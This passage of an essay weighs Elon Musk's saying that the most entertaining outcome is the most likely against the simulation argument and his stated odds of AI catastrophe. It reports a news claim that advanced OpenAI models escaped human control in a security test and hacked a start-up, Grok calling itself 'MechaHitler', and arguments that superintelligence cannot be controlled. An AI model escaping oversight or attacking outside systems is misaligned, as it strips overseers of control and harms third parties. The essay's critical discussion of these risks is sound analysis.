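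Objections came within days. In a message that Hanson answered on 13 March 2001, the cryptographer Hal Finney called the paper "a bit 'iffy'" after counting 21 uses of "if", and complained that such speculation depends on what the simulators want. The philosopher Mark Walker agreed, writing in a passage quoted in Hanson's reply to him that "It all depends on the motivations of the experimenters." If they want to watch people who don't know about the simulation, Walker argued, we ought to act as if we weren't in one. In the paper, Hanson guesses at future motives from the simulations people like to make now. He concedes that the mixture will change in ways we can't anticipate and that tastes in entertainment vary, so he recommends the features that good stories nearly always share.

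Bostrom was not persuaded. "We don't have any direct access to how the simulators set it up," he told Brooks (2002) in *Life's a sim and then you're deleted*, adding that anyone who changed their life because of the idea would be "a mad loony". He is gentler in his FAQ, where he grants that Hanson's considerations may be sound as far as they go, but calls them "quite weak" and says other considerations partly outweigh them.

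The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects on different grounds. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that you should act as if you are not in a simulation, even if you might be, because your decisions matter most if you are not. A person in base reality who reasons as you do will tend to make the same choice, and that choice can affect a real future, while a simulated person's choice may affect only a world that somebody is about to switch off. If there are no simulators, someone who picks a fight to amuse them starts a conflict without making the world any more likely to continue.

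## The saying in Musk's remarks on AI and its risks

Musk was talking about AI safety when he brought up the saying with Patel. He had praised Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for finding ways to look inside the mind of an AI. But he said he didn't like everything about the company and was "a little worried that there's a tendency". He didn't finish the thought, and instead gave the switch-off argument and added that the simulators seem especially fond of irony. According to Patel's transcript, he cited the names of AI companies as evidence.

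Musk said that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is not mid (slang for mediocre), that Stability AI, which also makes one, is unstable, and that OpenAI is closed. He added, "Anthropic? Misanthropic." John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, was interviewing Musk with Patel and asked what this meant for X. Musk replied that he had deliberately picked a name that nobody can invert, and called it "largely irony-proof".

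This is Musk's clearest application of the saying to AI, and it is mostly a joke. Even if taken seriously, it would be weak evidence for the saying. Companies tend to name themselves after what they hope to be, so any company that disappoints people is likely to have an ironic name. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed because they are very expensive to train and it wants to sell access to them, which explains the irony without simulators who want to be entertained. Musk also chose names that fit his point and left out ones that don't, such as Google DeepMind.

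The pattern also would not help predict whether a company will turn out well, because the irony in Midjourney's case is that its product is good. Mowshowitz points out that someone who believed the theory would choose a name with a good opposite, as Midjourney did. He adds that perhaps Musk should not have called Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus.

Musk came closer to a general forecast on The Katie Miller Podcast. When Miller asked which technology he hoped nobody would ever invent, he named a virus that could kill all humans, and more generally anything that destroys consciousness. He then said the future would "look very interesting" and offered the saying as his theory for predicting it.

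He didn't mention AI in that answer, but if we apply the theory to AI, it predicts an eventful future between extinction and utopia, probably with a good deal of fighting, because Musk thinks an audience would tire of either extreme. This differs from what Musk says he expects.

### The odds Musk gives

When Musk talks about AI without using the saying, he usually predicts that it will go very well and then mentions a substantial chance of disaster. At a summit in Riyadh in October 2024, he said AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted that he was raising billions of dollars for his own AI at the time. Early in 2025, he told Rogan that a good outcome was 80% likely, with only a "20% chance of annihilation", according to Sportskeeda.

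In July 2025 Musk presented Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, and said the speed of AI's progress was "in some ways a little terrifying". He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would turn out badly, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, also reported that Grok had attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on X the day before the launch.

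That summer, at X Takeover 2025, an event for Tesla fans, Musk put the chance of an "awesome" future at "80%, maybe 90%". He described the remaining 10% or so as a situation "like Terminator", the film series in which machines try to exterminate humanity. He added that "we got to be cautious about that", according to a transcript from PolitiQuote, an index of politicians' remarks on video.

These figures are fairly consistent, though "goes bad" covers more than "annihilation" does. They are also alarming. For comparison, the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is about 17%. Musk gave no calculation for his figures, but they can't have come from the saying, because he gives by far the highest probability to the sort of future he thinks would make an audience leave.

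By the end of 2025 he sounded more resigned. He told Miller that he had been having nightmares about AI many days in a row, and asked, "What am I supposed to do about it?" He said that he would certainly slow down AI and robotics if he could, but that he couldn't. He also complained that people confuse what he predicts with what he wants.

In January 2026, on the Moonshots podcast, Peter Diamandis asked how the world could get to "universal high income", Musk's term for a future in which machines make everyone rich, instead of social unrest. Musk answered "Why not both?" and confirmed that this was his prediction. The reason he gave, in The Singju Post's transcript, was that so much change would frighten people, not that the combination would be more entertaining. Later, when Diamandis asked whether rival superintelligent systems would get along, Musk said there might be "some Darwinian element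 to it", and suggested looking on the bright side.

The phrase "enjoy the ride" comes from an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, in July 2026. Musk said he still worried about AI but had come to a "philosophical conclusion" in favor of optimism. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, so one could "be sad about it or join the club". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) notes that The Economist recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up. Musk may not have known about this, so it would be unfair to read his remark as a response to it. But he already put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10% to 20%.

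In August he spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), citing a report in The Information, asked in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* why it matters who builds it first if nobody will be able to control it.

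### The audience and the people in the film

The First World War film that Musk described to Miller also shows why an interesting future could be a terrible one. The audience came to see the shelling and is in no danger from it, but the soldiers would have preferred to avoid it.

Suppose AI could lead to a long peace, a decade of riots or a world war. An onlooker who wants drama might rank the war first and the peace last, but nearly everyone living through it would reverse that order. If the saying were true, we should expect the war. "Enjoy the ride" would suit the onlooker, but everyone else would have an excellent reason to slow down and prepare.

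Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that his grandfather had served for almost six years in the Second World War, saw his friends killed in front of him, and afterwards told anyone who asked about it to shut up. Musk worried that few people alive today, at least in the US, understand how horrible war is.

His remark at the Grok 4 launch is harder to reconcile with this. Wanting to be alive to see AI go badly makes sense for a spectator, or for someone curious enough to accept the harm. But he would be caught in the disaster with everyone else, and most of them haven't agreed to be harmed.

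Musk's main hope for AI safety also depends on humans having an audience, in this case the AI. He told Patel that it would be "foolish to assume" that humans could control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He thinks they can try to give it good values, most importantly truth-seeking and curiosity. He argued that a curious AI would keep humanity around because a future in which it can watch humans develop is more interesting than one with "a bunch of rocks".

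Patel objected that humans might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would lose all the information humans carry. He conceded that these were "only probabilities". Mowshowitz replied that an AI that cared about variety could simply make its robots different from one another. He also argued that humans would have to be more interesting than everything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than rocks. If the AI did keep humans and arranged their lives to be as interesting as possible to itself, he asked, "do you think you're going to be having a good time?"

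I think Mowshowitz has the better of this exchange.

Being interesting to a superintelligence would not guarantee that humans are treated well, just as in the switch-off argument it might keep a simulation running without helping the people inside. In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk compared humanity's future under superintelligence to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people observe from a distance and don't try to rule, according to Huxiu's Chinese write-up, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). People do find chimpanzees interesting, but they have also destroyed much of their habitat, used them in medical experiments, and set the reserve's boundaries without giving them a say.

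### The case that it is fatalism

On the less charitable reading, the saying expresses a spectator's fatalism that lets Musk take part in a race he considers dangerous. He is often fatalistic in the 2026 interviews. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarizes him as saying in The Economist's interview that superintelligence is inevitable and nobody can stop or slow it, so we might as well enjoy the ride.

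Even if superintelligence is inevitable, joining the race to build it can still do harm, because another well-funded competitor can make it arrive sooner and leave less time to make it safe. The companies are also partly responsible for making it inevitable, since each says that the others would carry on without it.

Mowshowitz gives Musk credit for admitting that humans won't control a vastly smarter AI, but notes that Musk is "still planning on building it". He thinks Musk is trying to deal with the risk in ways that let him justify his actions and sleep at night. He also quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger, who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Bensinger says that having to hope an AI will find humans worth keeping is "not our real situation", because people can still call for an international ban. He grants that a ban isn't the default outcome, but says that people can make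 it more likely by lobbying their representatives and writing op-eds, and that there are no better options.

Musk has an answer to Landymore's question. If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, its values matter even more, and whoever builds it first may get to choose them. This answer makes the August argument coherent, but the argument then depends on xAI being better than its competitors at instilling good values. The MechaHitler episode is evidence against this, and so is Mowshowitz's report that xAI's former safety team has left. Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

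This fatalism doesn't depend on the saying, however. Musk thinks AI is unstoppable because companies and countries are competing to build it, and that reason would hold even if simulators didn't prefer entertaining outcomes. Mowshowitz does suggest a direct link, reading the passage about company names as implying that Musk lets simulation theory affect his decisions, but he adds a question mark and doesn't name a decision.

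### The case that it is a joke

The more charitable reading is that the saying is a joke Musk enjoys, and that he thinks about risk in the ordinary way when the outcome matters, as in his argument for settling Mars. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2021, less than a year after he posted the saying, he urged people to think in "probabilities, not certainties". He called a self-sustaining city on Mars "life insurance for life", supposing for argument's sake a 1% chance per century of an event that ends civilization, a figure he attributed to Stephen Hawking.

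A risk of 1% per century sounds small, but it accumulates. The chance of getting through n centuries is

0.99^n

which is about 90% for 1,000 years and 37% for 10,000. If Mars had a city that could survive without supplies from Earth, and the two planets' risks were equal and independent, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 in 10,000. Musk's reasoning here has nothing to do with which outcome is more entertaining. He also thought that the future would most likely be good, and wanted the insurance anyway.

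A Mars colony insures against the wrong risk if AI is the main danger. Musk puts the odds of AI going wrong at 10% to 20%, while a risk of 1% per century takes over 1,000 years to add up to 10% and about 2,200 years to reach 20%. The two planets' risks would also not be independent, because an AI able to destroy civilization on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Mowshowitz recalls that somebody supposedly once made this point to Musk by telling him that the AI would follow him there.

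In 2023 Musk told Fridman that there should be an objective third party, "like a referee", that could look at what the leading AI companies were doing. He said it could raise concerns publicly even without enforcement power. He gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google and warned about AI, and asked who at Google would speak up now that Hinton was gone.

Musk offered a new version of the proposal in the "enjoy the ride" interview. According to *Elon Musk on AI*, by the forum user SmokingJoe (2026), competing companies would examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. Rivals would have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, and two weeks isn't long to examine a system that might be hiding something. Still, Musk wouldn't have proposed this if he were content just to watch.

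On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Musk posted, "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). Seven months earlier Musk had joked that Anthropic was destined to be misanthropic, but he evidently didn't see this as a reason to distrust Amodei about the pace of AI development.

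The post seems to contradict his July remark that nobody could slow AI down. The two are consistent if he meant that no company could do it alone. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but also prefer to keep going if the others do. This was roughly his position in the October interview with Isaacson. In Huxiu's account, he said that AI still threatened humanity's existence and that no individual could halt the race. He could therefore either watch or take part, and he had chosen to take part because it was more meaningful and might let him influence how AI developed. This is hardly fatalism, since he hoped to have some influence, but a fatalist Musk would also have built AI. His three-word post also did not commit him to slowing down.

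### Whether the saying has guided a decision

The best evidence that the saying guided Musk would be a message or a colleague's testimony, dating from before a decision, that shows he favored an option because it was more entertaining or because he expected the most entertaining result. Without that, a choice his ordinary motives don't explain, such as turning down a safer and more profitable plan for a more dramatic one, would be suggestive. Provocative posts and grand product launches are weak evidence because they also bring him attention and customers.

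There doesn't seem to be any evidence that the saying influenced Musk's work on AI. In these interviews he gave competition, curiosity and the chance to influence the result as his reasons for working on AI, and never the saying. When he advised keeping things interesting, he didn't connect the advice with anything he had done at xAI.

The closest he has come is his claim that he deliberately made the name X irony-proof. That claim concerns a name, not a risk, and it is doubtful because he was already using the letter in 1999, when he co-founded an online bank called X.com.
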